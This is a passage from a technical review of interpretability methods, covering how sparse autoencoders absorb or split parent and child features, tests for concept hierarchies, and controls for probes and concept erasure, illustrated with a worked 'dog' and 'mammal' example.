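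Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, attribute more of the effect to the model itself. They argue that many features occupy several dimensions. The months, for example, form a ring in Mistral-7B. An SAE that can use only a few latents at a time for such a feature needs more and more directions to cover it as the permitted error shrinks. They also prove that the L1 penalty favours extra directions even when a small set would be enough. Their SAE replaces single directions with small groups of directions, and showed less absorption than standard SAEs on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. However, it reconstructed activations less well in the GPT-2 comparisons with matched budgets.

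This is a plausible cause of feature splitting, but absorption doesn't require it. Absorption was complete in the four-feature experiment, where every feature was a single direction. The SAE is also still part of this explanation, because a ring causes trouble only for a tool that assigns one direction to each latent.

For spelling, then, the SAE is the more likely cause of absorption. It is less clear how far this applies to concepts such as "mammal", because most published absorption rates are for first letters, where a probe can establish what the model represents. Less absorption also does not show that the new latents match the model's features. The Matryoshka loss rewards general latents whenever specific features have something in common, so it could produce a "mammal" latent even for a model that represents only particular animals such as dogs and cats.

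## Whether parent and child features in a sparse autoencoder are discovered or built in

Researchers also look for hierarchies among an SAE's own latents by comparing SAEs of different sizes or checking which latents fire together. When two latents look like parent and child, the relation may reflect something in the model. It may also result from the SAE's size and training, or just from the fact that a general concept includes its specific cases.

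### Latents that divide up a concept

In feature splitting, several latents in a larger SAE divide up a concept that one latent covers in a smaller SAE. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) first reported it in SAEs for a one-layer transformer. For example, a smaller SAE had one latent for base64, a format that writes arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger SAE, one latent fired on letters in base64, another on digits, and a third on base64 that encodes ordinary characters.

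Chanin and colleagues test for splits with a k-sparse probe, a linear probe that can use only the $k$ most useful latents. They count a split when allowing one more latent raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, and they use the same rule in their absorption rate. In an SAE on layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, the score for the letter L jumped when the probe could use both the lowercase and the capital latent, while the score for N hardly changed.

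The jump shows that the two latents cover different L words, but it is weak evidence that the model treats "starts with L" as a parent with two children. Every L word starts with either a capital or a lowercase letter, so a latent for each case will together detect all L words. So would one latent for L words with an odd number of letters and another for those with an even number.

The size of the jump depends on how common each case is. Suppose one latent fires on all examples of a concept except a share $q$, a second latent fires on the rest, and neither makes a false detection. Adding the second latent raises F1 by

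$$1 - \frac{2(1-q)}{2-q} = \frac{q}{2-q}$$

which exceeds 0.03 once $q$ is about 6%. This has an odd consequence for measuring feature absorption. In the earlier example, dogs made up a fifth of mammals and the "mammal" latent was silent on all of them. The "dog" latent would raise F1 by 0.11, so the procedure would count a split. The absorption rate would then be zero, because no mammal leaves both latents silent. A common child therefore tends to register as a split, and a rare one, such as the word "short", as absorption.

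Chanin and colleagues don't regard splitting as a problem in itself, because the separate latents are easy to identify and may be more useful than a single one. That seems reasonable for detecting words that start with L, but splitting matters more to someone who wants to know which concepts the model has.

### Whether SAEs converge on one set of latents

Splitting would be easier to interpret if wider SAEs eventually converged on the model's own features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do. The paper calls a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones).

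To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE for GPT-2 into a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that worsened it mostly duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. Latents tended to improve the reconstruction if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with those of every latent in the smaller SAE. When the SAE grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents fell below this threshold, including one for the phrase "make sure". A wider SAE therefore adds some new concepts as well as splitting old ones.

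Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller ones, as if combining them. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active on a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine, one for each combination, and the sparsity penalty favours this set because only one latent is active.

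This example shows how an SAE can build a hierarchy. "Blue square" entails both "blue" and "square", so a researcher who compares the two SAEs will find nine children, each with two parents. The larger SAE creates these combinations, which the network does not store, and each child entails its parents because of how the labels are defined.

Leask and colleagues then trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, space and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

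The components are therefore meaningful, but they need not be the model's basic units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and its training favours sparse decompositions just as the original SAE's did. Absorption would also put a "scientist" direction into the "Einstein" latent, so the result is consistent with the SAE having merged a parent feature into its child.

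The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depend partly on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) changed only these weights between training runs of an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and the runs shared just 30% of their features. A parent and child that appear in one run may therefore have no counterpart in the next.

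### When the child fires only with the parent

The usual test for a hierarchy inside one SAE is coverage, the share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{tokens on which both latents fire}}{\text{tokens on which the child fires}}$$

A pair passes if this share exceeds a chosen threshold.

If two latents accurately detect "dog" and "mammal", coverage is 1 whether or not the model links the two concepts. With full absorption, coverage is 0. Coverage therefore depends heavily on how the SAE splits the concepts between its latents.

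Unrelated latents can also pass by chance. Suppose a parent fires on 30% of tokens and a child has fired ten times in the sample. If the two are independent, the parent covers all ten firings with probability

$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.000006$$

An SAE with 16,384 latents has 268 million ordered pairs, so about 1,600 would pass by chance if every pair had these rates.

No SAE could have these rates for every pair, since the same latent cannot be both common and rare. If 100 latents fire on 30% of tokens and each of the others fires ten times, we should expect about ten false pairs. But the number rises steeply with the parent's firing rate. A single latent that fires on half of all tokens would have about 16 false children. According to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), several studies have found latents that fire on more than 10% or even 50% of tokens.

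Requiring the child to fire more times solves much of this problem, if the firings come from different texts. Ten firings in one article about elections are closer to one observation than to ten. A lenient threshold that allows one miss in ten makes the problem worse, because the 30% parent then passes about 24 times as often.

Coverage also needs a reference value. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) scores parents and children on several measures and gives chance-level values for some of them, such as 0.5 for whether the parent's activation dominates the child's. For coverage, the natural reference is the parent's own firing rate. A coverage of 0.6 is 60 times that reference if the parent fires on 1% of tokens, but only equal to it if the parent fires on 60%.

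### Tree SAE's additional condition

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that coverage can also fail for reasons other than chance. One of its parent latents fires mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Two of the children that coverage identified are specialised cases of this, but a third fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". It was identified as a child because the time latent fires weakly on those words, and coverage counts any activation above zero.

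They therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to distinguish the tokens on which the child fires from all other tokens, and take its weight vector $d_c^*$ as the direction of the child's concept. With $d_p$ and $d_c$ as the decoder directions of parent and child, the score is

$$\min\big(d_c^{*\top} d_c,\; d_c^{*\top} d_p\big)$$

A high score requires both latents to write something in the direction of the child's concept. The time latent scored high with its two specialised children and much lower with the political one.

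Neither condition is enough alone. For a latent that fires on "Monday", the time latent ranked only third in similarity to the probe direction. A latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" ranked second, although it is not a more general version of "Monday", so the coverage condition is needed to exclude it.

The score depends on the probe's negative examples. In the earlier network with orthogonal "mammal" and "dog" features, the difference between the means for dogs and everything else has a cosine of 0.64 with the mammal feature, but the difference between the means for dogs and other mammals has a cosine of 0. A true parent would therefore fail the condition if the probe learned only what separates the child from other members of the parent category. The condition is best read as a check that the parent's direction is present in examples of the child.

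Cao, Nhat and colleagues also built an SAE around the two conditions. Tree SAE assigns each latent to a parent or to the root of the tree, and lets it fire only when its parent fires. Each level, together with the levels above it, has to reconstruct the activation, much as in a Matryoshka SAE. Training also moves inactive latents to parents that fire often or leave large errors.

The Tree SAE experiments used SAEs with about 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. For 100 parents in each SAE, the researchers counted the candidate pairs in which both decoder directions were among the five most similar to the child's probe. Tree SAE produced substantially more such pairs than Matryoshka, Top-k and matching-pursuit SAEs. It roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and siblings fired together less than 3% of the time. One drawback is that more of its latents never fire.

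These results show that Tree SAE is good at producing pairs that satisfy the definition, but they are much weaker evidence that GPT-2 contains the same tree. Coverage between an assigned parent and child is always 1 because the architecture prevents the child from activating when the parent is inactive. Training also encourages the reconstruction condition. The supporting proof considers two latents that jointly represent one child concept, and shows that the loss pulls the parent's direction towards that concept. The proof doesn't require the parent to represent a broader concept, so the loss could align a parent with whatever children the method assigns to it.

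This pressure doesn't always succeed. The time latent, for example, has a political child. Ordinary Top-k SAEs, which have no tree, provide better evidence for a relation in the activations. Among the 20 children with the highest coverage for each parent, those with higher coverage met the reconstruction condition more often. The two properties therefore tend to occur together even when training does not impose them, though latents for nested concepts would show this whenever the parent's direction is present in examples of the child.

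### When children collapse into a parent

In HiPACE, Zhang and colleagues study "absorption" in their own sense of the word, in which child features disappear into a shared parent direction.

Let $v$ be the parent direction, and let each child be $v + \alpha r_i$, where the $r_i$ are unit vectors orthogonal to $v$ and to one another. The number $\alpha$ determines how much the children differ. If $k$ children are present at once, the activation is

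$$x = kv + \alpha \sum_i r_i$$

Suppose every active latent costs $\lambda$, regardless of its strength. An SAE with one latent per child reconstructs $x$ exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. An SAE with only a parent latent pays $\lambda$ once but loses the differences between the children, which adds a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent alone is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

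With $\alpha = 0.5$, this threshold is 0.5 for two active children and 0.31 for five. With one active child, there is no threshold, because the child's latent gives a loss of $\lambda$ and the parent's gives $\lambda + \alpha^2$, so the parent alone is always worse. Having one active child is the normal case for mutually exclusive categories such as dog and cat. The theory applies more naturally to a text about a fruit salad, where "apple" and "pear" may both be active.

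Zhang and colleagues compared the losses of the two strategies on artificial data for 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha$. The observed threshold was within 15% of the prediction every time. This mainly confirms the algebra, because they compared the same two strategies without training an SAE. Trained Top-k SAEs are a stronger test, and their transition came within one step of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings.

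For real data, they used families of nouns from WordNet, such as a category and its members, with an SAE on Pythia-160m. They preregistered the measure and success criterion for the main test. For each of 50 families, they estimated $\alpha^2$ and calculated a threshold, using the number of children in the family, $K$, in place of $k$. They then measured the share of words in the family that had the same strongest latent. A higher threshold should mean less sharing, so they required a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41.

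Zhang and colleagues trace the wrong sign mainly to family size. In a family of $K$ children, even if every child has its own strongest latent, the most common latent still accounts for $1/K$ of the words, which is 25% for four children and 10% for ten. The factor $K/(K-1)$ in the predicted threshold also falls as families grow. Small families therefore score higher on both the share and the predicted threshold, even if the SAE merges nothing. After a correction for the $1/K$ baseline, the correlation was close to zero, so the corrected result does not support the prediction either.

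They then developed another measure, the decoder gap. It compares how well SAE decoder directions match a direction for the parent and directions for the children. They chose the exact version for each layer on the original families, froze it and applied it to families they had not used. The correlations with the predicted threshold were:

| Measure | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared strongest latent, 50 families | +0.41 | −0.35 |
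| Decoder gap, same 50 families | −0.68 | −0.93 |
| Decoder gap, unseen families (75 at layer 6, 41 at layer 11) | −0.61 | −0.91 |

The decoder-gap figures control for family size. Zhang and colleagues froze the measure before testing it on unseen families, so those results are good evidence that they had not just fitted it to the first 50 families. They also replaced the true children with children from other families, and none of 500 random draws gave a correlation as strong as the real one at either layer.

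It is less clear what the correlation measures. For a fixed family size, the predicted threshold varies only with $\alpha^2$, the spread of the children around their common direction. That spread and the decoder gap both come from the activations of the same words, so they may be correlated simply because tighter families give clearer parent directions, with no trade-off between sparsity and error. The random siblings only partly address this, because groups of unrelated words are probably all loose, and with less variation in spread a correlation is harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not match the random groups for word frequency or similarity of spelling.

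The larger problem is that the real-data test uses the number of children in the family in place of the number of active children. A prompt that contains only "apple" has one active child, however many fruits WordNet lists, and the theory predicts no collapse for one active child. To vary the number of active children directly, Zhang and colleagues added together the stored activations of one to four children. The response along the parent direction rose with the number of children added. But this rise is expected if every child contains $v$, because the sum of four children then contains $4v$.

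Their interventions suggest that the model uses a direction common to the family. Adding the parent direction at layer 6 shifted the model's preference towards the correct category by 0.052 in log-odds, reversing the direction shifted it by −0.047, and random directions had almost no effect. Adding a child direction also shifted it by 0.052, so these results don't show that the SAE or the model separates the parent from its children.

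### Nested features that SAEs fail to find

Artificial data can show how an SAE handles a hierarchy known to exist. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, used such data to map when an SAE recovers the features and when it merges parent with child. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs. In a chosen share of the pairs, the child could occur only when the parent did.

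None of the 200 training runs recovered the features, which required a separate latent for every feature, each with a cosine of at least 0.95. No latent met the definition of a merged pair. In this outcome, which Plascencia calls a diffuse phase, the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but the best cosine for a typical feature was only about 0.5 to 0.7. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method, covering all 165 planned settings, also produced no recoveries or merges, though a third of those runs had too few latents to recover every feature.

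The share of nested pairs made little difference, even when every feature belonged to one. This seems to conflict with the four-feature experiment of Chanin and colleagues, in which nesting reliably caused absorption. But the conditions were very different. Chanin and colleagues used orthogonal features, while Plascencia's 256 features had to overlap in 64 dimensions. Plascencia's SAEs also used about 75 to 125 latents on an average input, although only four to eight features were present. That is more active latents than dimensions, so the code was hardly sparse. Nesting also made the child features rarer, so the study cannot separate the effect of nesting from that of rarity.

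The result is therefore a poor guide to how often well-tuned SAEs merge parents and children. It does show that when an SAE doesn't merge them, this is no evidence that it has found them, and that excellent reconstruction doesn't prove it has either.

SAEs are also biased toward common features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on 3,200 artificial features, some far more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and Top-k recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

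These features occurred independently, with no hierarchy, but the finding matters for hierarchies because a parent is always at least as common as its child. An SAE that finds only common features will tend to include "mammal" and omit "aardvark". Its dictionary could therefore be full of general concepts because they occur more often, even if the model represents the specific concepts equally well.

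### SAEs on transformers that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned no relations between concepts, so anything an SAE finds there must come from the text, the architecture or the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies. They rated the latents much as SAEBench does, except that the language model had to judge which marked tokens activated a latent rather than which texts did.

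In many settings, especially with the larger models, the AUROC of these judgements was similar for trained and random networks. It fell almost to chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. Latents can therefore be easy to describe even when the network has learned nothing, as long as each token always enters it as the same vector.

Changing the SAE instead of the network leads to a similar conclusion. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations while fixing parts of the SAEs at random values or keeping their decoder directions close to a random start. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits to the model, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE's latents, or the relations between them, belong to the model.

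Heap and colleagues did find a clear difference in later layers, where latents in the trained models spread their activity over more distinct tokens. Latents in the random networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. They did not test for hierarchies, but this difference suggests that parents depend on training more than children do. A latent for the token "dog" needs only a consistent input vector, but one that fires on "dog", "whale" and "bat" needs something that the activations for those words have in common, which random weights are unlikely to supply. However, one of the randomised copies kept the trained input vectors, which could have supplied the common element.

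## Controls that separate a concept from the concepts it entails

Most controls for probes and concept vectors vary one concept while holding another fixed, then check what changes. When one concept entails the other, the first cannot be present without the second, so some of the combinations these controls need cannot exist. How well a control works therefore depends on which of the four combinations of present and absent concepts it uses.

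### Random labels, independent and nested

A probe can succeed because the activations contain a concept or because the probe itself has learned the task. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to tell how much the probe contributes. Their main experiment used probes that assign each word one of 45 parts of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

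| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have done nearly as well by memorising. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probe accuracy.

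*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" a single label, although it can be a noun or a verb, which makes the task almost purely a memory exercise and unlike real language. This objection matters less for concept hierarchies, where a word usually has the same label in every sentence; for example, "dog" is always labelled a mammal. But fixed labels also let a probe solve the real task by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang note that, chance aside, control accuracy cannot exceed the share of test words that also occurred in training. Testing a mammal probe only on words it has not seen in training therefore directly prevents it from relying on memorised words.

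Neither precaution affects logical overlap. Suppose a researcher draws random labels for "dog" and "mammal" separately. The random dogs are no longer a subset of the random mammals, so the two concept vectors have a cosine near 0 in pure noise. With the real labels from the test set of 1,000 items, the cosine in pure noise is 0.58. A researcher who compared the two cosines would attribute to the model an overlap that comes from the labels.

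The random labels have to be nested in the same way as the real ones. There are several ways to nest them, and they give very different baselines. The first row of the table is for pure noise, and the others are for the imaginary network in which "mammal" and "dog" have orthogonal features.

| Parent list | Child list | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 250 random items | 100 random items from the parent list | 0.58 |
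| 250 mammals | 100 random mammals | 1.00 |
| 100 dogs and 150 random non-dogs | 100 dogs | 1.00 |
| 250 mammals | 100 dogs | 0.88 |

A random sample of mammals has the same average activation as mammals in general, so its vector points in the same direction as the mammal vector. The vector for real dogs has a lower cosine with the mammal vector, 0.88, because dogs also have a feature of their own. That value would seem surprisingly high to someone who used only the first control and surprisingly low to someone who used only the second. The second control is more useful for deciding whether the network distinguishes dogs from other mammals.

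*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies similar controls to positions in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from that chain will recover the answer. Patching succeeds more often with states from earlier positions, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main text beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC margin of about 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

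One control for a hierarchy is to shuffle the label "dog" among the mammals. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can do no better on new items than detect mammals, which gives an AUROC of 0.917 on the full test set. Even a perfect dog probe would beat this control by only 0.083. On a test set of only mammals, it would win by 0.5, so researchers should report the comparison on that set.

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) change what the labels mean while keeping their structure. They trained a transformer on programs that steer a robot around a grid, then probed its activations for the robot's position and direction and whether it faced a rock. The baseline used the same programs with the meanings of the actions permuted, so that "turn right" might mean "turn left". Both versions are equally hard to learn, so any advantage for the real meanings must come from the model.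 Comparing against this baseline reversed the ranking of the results. For states that the training data did not determine, probes with one and two hidden layers reached accuracies of about 52% and 58%, but only 4 and 7 points of that came from the model. For states that the data did determine, the accuracies were lower, at 48% and 51%, but 12 and 15 points came from the model.

It is hard to separate "dog" from "mammal" because there is no corpus in which dogs are not mammals. Jin and Rinard ask what text would look like in a world where "dog" was an adverb, and conclude that a measurement is always biased when a task has only one right answer. Researchers can approximate a corpus with different entailments by inventing categories, either in a small model's training data or in a prompt, as David and Fomin did with family trees of arbitrary nouns.

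### Holding the entailed concept fixed

Klein's service probes were equivalent in AUROC but differed widely in how far opinions about the food moved them. Four measurements go beyond AUROC:

- Uncorrelated training gives the probe examples in which the nuisance is equally common with and without the target.
- Leakage is how well the score ranks the nuisance when the target is fixed. It averages the distance of that AUROC from 0.5 over examples with and without the target.
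- Conflict is the AUROC for the target on examples where target and nuisance disagree.
- Counterfactual sensitivity is the average change in the score when an edit to the text changes only the nuisance, as a share of the gap between the target's two classes.

Klein also used placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, and kept only those edits that two language models judged to be clean.

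Training examples can create a dependence on a nuisance that is unrelated to the target in ordinary text. In product reviews, writers refer to themselves about equally often whether they are pleased or not. Klein created a dependence by selecting training reviews so that first-person wording agreed with negative sentiment 90% of the time. Adding or removing that wording then typically moved the sentiment score by 12% to 17% of the gap, compared with 5% to 6% for words like "not", which are ordinarily more common in negative reviews.

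A probe's AUROC did not reliably predict its sensitivity to the nuisance, as the rank correlation between them ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings. Choosing the probe with the best conflict score worked better, reducing sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 for the service probes on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the nuisance directions before training helped more. It reduced sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.07 for occupation with gender as the nuisance, and from 0.17 to 0.07 for sentiment with first-person wording as the nuisance, without a meaningful loss of AUROC.

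All of these pairs are correlated, and none is entailed. A surgeon can be a man or a woman, and a pleased customer can write with or without "I". For entailed concepts, many of the measurements are undefined:

| Target and nuisance | Uncorrelated training | Leakage | Conflict | Edits to the nuisance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, mammal (subset) | impossible | among non-dogs | undefined | among non-dogs |
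| red, blue (disjointness) | impossible | among non-red items | defined | among non-red items |
| human, nonhuman (negation) | impossible | undefined | same as ordinary AUROC | impossible |
| couch, sofa (equivalence) | impossible | undefined | undefined | impossible |

Conflict is undefined for "dog" and "mammal" because its positive examples would be dogs that are not mammals. Leakage loses the half that compares dogs with one another, but the half that compares non-dogs is still useful. Among non-dogs, the perfect mammal detector from the worked example ranks every cat above every trout, which is the worst possible result. A score that depends only on the dog feature gives cats and trout the same value. An edit that replaces "cat" with "trout" tests the same thing.

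A dog score that also rises for other mammals isn't necessarily faulty, because a good representation of "dog" may well include traits that dogs share with other mammals, such as having fur and feeding their young with milk. Dependence on the nuisance is an error in the case of food and service, but with "dog" and "mammal" it is an error only if someone claims that the score is specific to dogs.

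*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) offers a simple check on whether a probe's accuracy shows that it detects its concept. The researchers trained ordinary probes for 148 concepts, such as "horse", on an image classifier. They then trained a second set using images that the ordinary probes had wrongly accepted as the "positive" examples, so that a "horse" probe saw no horses in training. The second set averaged 74% accuracy on the real concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes, and the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was 0.62. For a child concept such as "dog", a natural version of this check uses near misses as the positives, for example by training a probe to tell cats and whales from trout. If that probe detects dogs about as well as the dog probe does, the dog probe's accuracy is no evidence that it detects anything narrower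 than mammals.

### Vectors that share their negative examples

Nicolson and colleagues call a concept vector "entangled" if it also separates examples of another concept. They show that entanglement can lead to a wrong explanation of a network's behaviour. Their test measures how often a small step along a concept vector raises the network's score for a class. In a dataset where only triangles were red, the test showed "red" as important for the class "striped triangles", although colour has nothing to do with that class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on red. "Red" appeared important because its vector pointed partly towards "triangle".

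In their skin-lesion experiments, Nicolson and colleagues found that concepts with opposite meanings often became each other's closest match when the negative examples were images marked "absent". The vector for regular vascular structures had a cosine of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative cosines with all the others. The researchers suspect that the shared negatives caused this pattern, which disappeared when the negatives were random images.

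A small calculation supports this. Let "regular", "irregular" and "absent" have orthogonal features $r$, $i$ and $a$ of length 1. If the negatives for each concept are an equal mix of the other two groups, the vectors for "regular" and "irregular" have a cosine of −0.5, as with red and green earlier. If the negatives are only the "absent" images, the vectors are $r - a$ and $i - a$, and

$$\cos(r-a,\; i-a) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5$$

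The same network therefore gives −0.5 or 0.5, depending on which negatives are used. Pure noise also gives 0.5 in the second case if the three groups are the same size.

### Predicting activations from labels

One way to avoid choosing negatives for each concept is to analyse all the concepts together. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) do this with an encoding probe, a linear regression that predicts activations from several sets of known features, rather than features from activations. They drop one set, refit the regression and measure how much more of the variation in the activations is left unexplained. The increase indicates what that set contributes beyond the others.

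They applied it to the text model BERT and several versions of the speech model wav2vec2. In a version trained to transcribe speech, an ordinary probe could identify the speaker from the top layers more often than chance, but speaker identity explained very little of those layers' variation. Adding syntactic features to word vectors improved the predictions in every model. But the syntactic features also included facts about the sentence, such as its length and each word's depth in the syntax tree, so the result doesn't show that grammatical category alone adds anything beyond word vectors.

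For a subset, the encoding probe works better than one might expect. Let $M$ be 1 for mammals and $D$ be 1 for dogs, and fit

$$h = b_0 + b_M M + b_D D$$

The coefficient $b_M$ is the difference between mammals other than dogs and non-mammals, and $b_D$ is the difference between dogs and other mammals. In the worked example, these are exactly $p$ and $c$. The regression gives the right contrasts even if we don't specify which concept is the parent, because it needs only the three filled cells. It cannot show whether the dog feature would also appear in a dog that was not a mammal, since no data could include such a dog.

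The measure of contribution is less satisfactory. In the same example, dropping the dog label leaves 22% of the variation unexplained, and dropping the mammal label leaves 45%. Either label can explain the remaining third. A researcher can choose examples that eliminate this shared part when two concepts are only correlated, but when one is a subset of the other, some always remains, and the amount depends on the mix of items.

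The measure fails completely when two concepts are equivalent or one is the negation of the other. Their labels then always agree or always disagree, so dropping either one loses no information. "Couch" and "sofa" would each appear to contribute nothing, even if together they explained all the variation. Shen and colleagues also caution that the contribution of a feature set depends on its size and richness, and that the method measures association, not how the model uses the information.

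### Erasing "mammal"

Another type of control removes one concept from the activations and checks whether the other is still there. If a dog probe still works after "mammal" is removed, that alone may not show that the network represents the two separately.

In the 1,000-item example, the mammal vector is $v = p + 0.4c$. We can project it out by subtracting from each activation its component along $v$. What remains lies along a single direction, and the items have these positions on it:

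| Items | Number | Position after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 100 | 0.56 |
| Other mammals | 150 | −0.37 |
| Non-mammals | 750 | 0 |

The average over all 250 mammals is $(100 \times 0.56 - 150 \times 0.37)/250$, which is 0 apart from rounding. The erasure removed the difference in means between mammals and non-mammals, so it was a complete success by that standard. But a threshold at 0.3 still picks out every dog, and every dog is a mammal. The distance from 0, a nonlinear score, separates all the mammals from all the non-mammals.

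More careful methods have the same limit. *LEACE* (2023) changes the activations as little as possible while removing all covariance between them and a concept. Afterwards, no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower average loss than a constant guess. In this example, LEACE subtracts $p + 0.4c$ from every mammal, apart from a constant shift. Dogs end up at $0.6c$, other mammals at $-0.4c$ and non-mammals at 0. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept, and that a linear score can still beat chance on AUROC when the class means are equal. Here, scoring activations along $-c$ ranks a random mammal above a random non-mammal 60% of the time.

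No method can remove every trace of "mammal" and keep "dog", because anything that identifies dogs also identifies some mammals. If we remove only $p$, the network's own mammal feature, the dog feature alone still identifies mammals with an AUROC of 0.70. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) proposes "purity" as a measure of how little information a concept's subspace contains about other concepts. By this measure, even a perfect subspace for "dog" would be impure with respect to "mammal".

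Erasing the child does more damage. The dog vector is $0.833p + c$, and LEACE in effect subtracts it from the dogs. This leaves dogs with $0.167p$, while other mammals keep $p$. On the mammal feature, dogs are then a sixth of the way from non-mammals to other mammals, and a detector with its threshold halfway would miss all of them. A researcher might conclude that the model relies on "dog" to recognise dogs as mammals, when the erasure itself removed most of the mammal feature from dogs.

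The remedy is to erase a direction measured within the parent concept. The difference between dogs and other mammals gives $c$, and removing $c$ makes dogs look like any other mammal. To remove "mammal" from a dog feature instead, Klein's method measures the nuisance direction with the target held fixed, then removes it. Because every dog is a mammal, this direction can be measured only among non-dogs, where the difference between mammals and non-mammals gives $p$. Removing $p$ leaves a dog feature that no longer responds to cats.

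In real networks, these contrasts are estimates and will contain other things. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a probe still used other features under conditions made as favourable as possible for learning only the target concept. Projecting out such a probe's direction also removes part of those features.

### Why forced orthogonality is not a finding

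*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* takes entangled concept vectors and trains them to be orthogonal. To the usual loss it adds a penalty on every cosine between two vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\|CC^\top - I\|^2$$

The rows of $C$ are the concept vectors, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. On 40 attributes of celebrity faces, the vectors became almost perfectly orthogonal while their average AUROC hardly fell. Some attributes, such as "pale skin", became easier to detect, while others, such as "young", became harder. When $\alpha$ was very large, AUROC dropped sharply. According to the paper, the vectors would then probably be little more than random orthogonal directions.

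Orthogonalizing concept vectors is useful for steering. Adding the original "necktie" vector to an image's encoding also added moustaches and glasses, whereas the orthogonal version added a necktie with much less of these other features. A user may well want a necktie without a moustache, since that combination is ordinary.

But the orthogonality comes from the loss, so it is not evidence that the network represents the concepts separately, even if the AUROC is high after training. In the worked example, rotating the dog vector until it is orthogonal to the mammal vector gives the direction left after projection, on which dogs score 0.56, other mammals −0.37 and non-mammals 0. Its cosine with the mammal vector is 0 and its AUROC for dogs is 1, and both would look like strong evidence of separate representations.

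They would look the same for almost any network. A dog's activation is $p + c = v + 0.6c$ and another mammal's is $p = v - 0.4c$. Removing $v$ leaves dogs and other mammals on opposite sides of 0 at any angle between $p$ and $c$, unless the two are parallel. Two features with a true cosine of 0.9 would pass as easily as two at a right angle.

The result also depends on which vector we rotate. If we keep the dog vector and rotate the mammal vector, dogs score only a sixth as high on "mammal" as other mammals do. Without noise, the AUROC for "mammal" is still 1, so it does not reveal this drop. Orthogonalising entailed concepts can therefore produce a parent vector that hardly responds to the child concept, much as feature absorption does in an SAE.

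### Edits that ask for an empty cell

No text describes a dog that is not a mammal, but a researcher can construct the corresponding activation by adding the dog feature without the mammal feature. Editing activations is therefore the only way to produce a combination of concepts that entailment rules out. It is less clear how the model should respond to such an activation.

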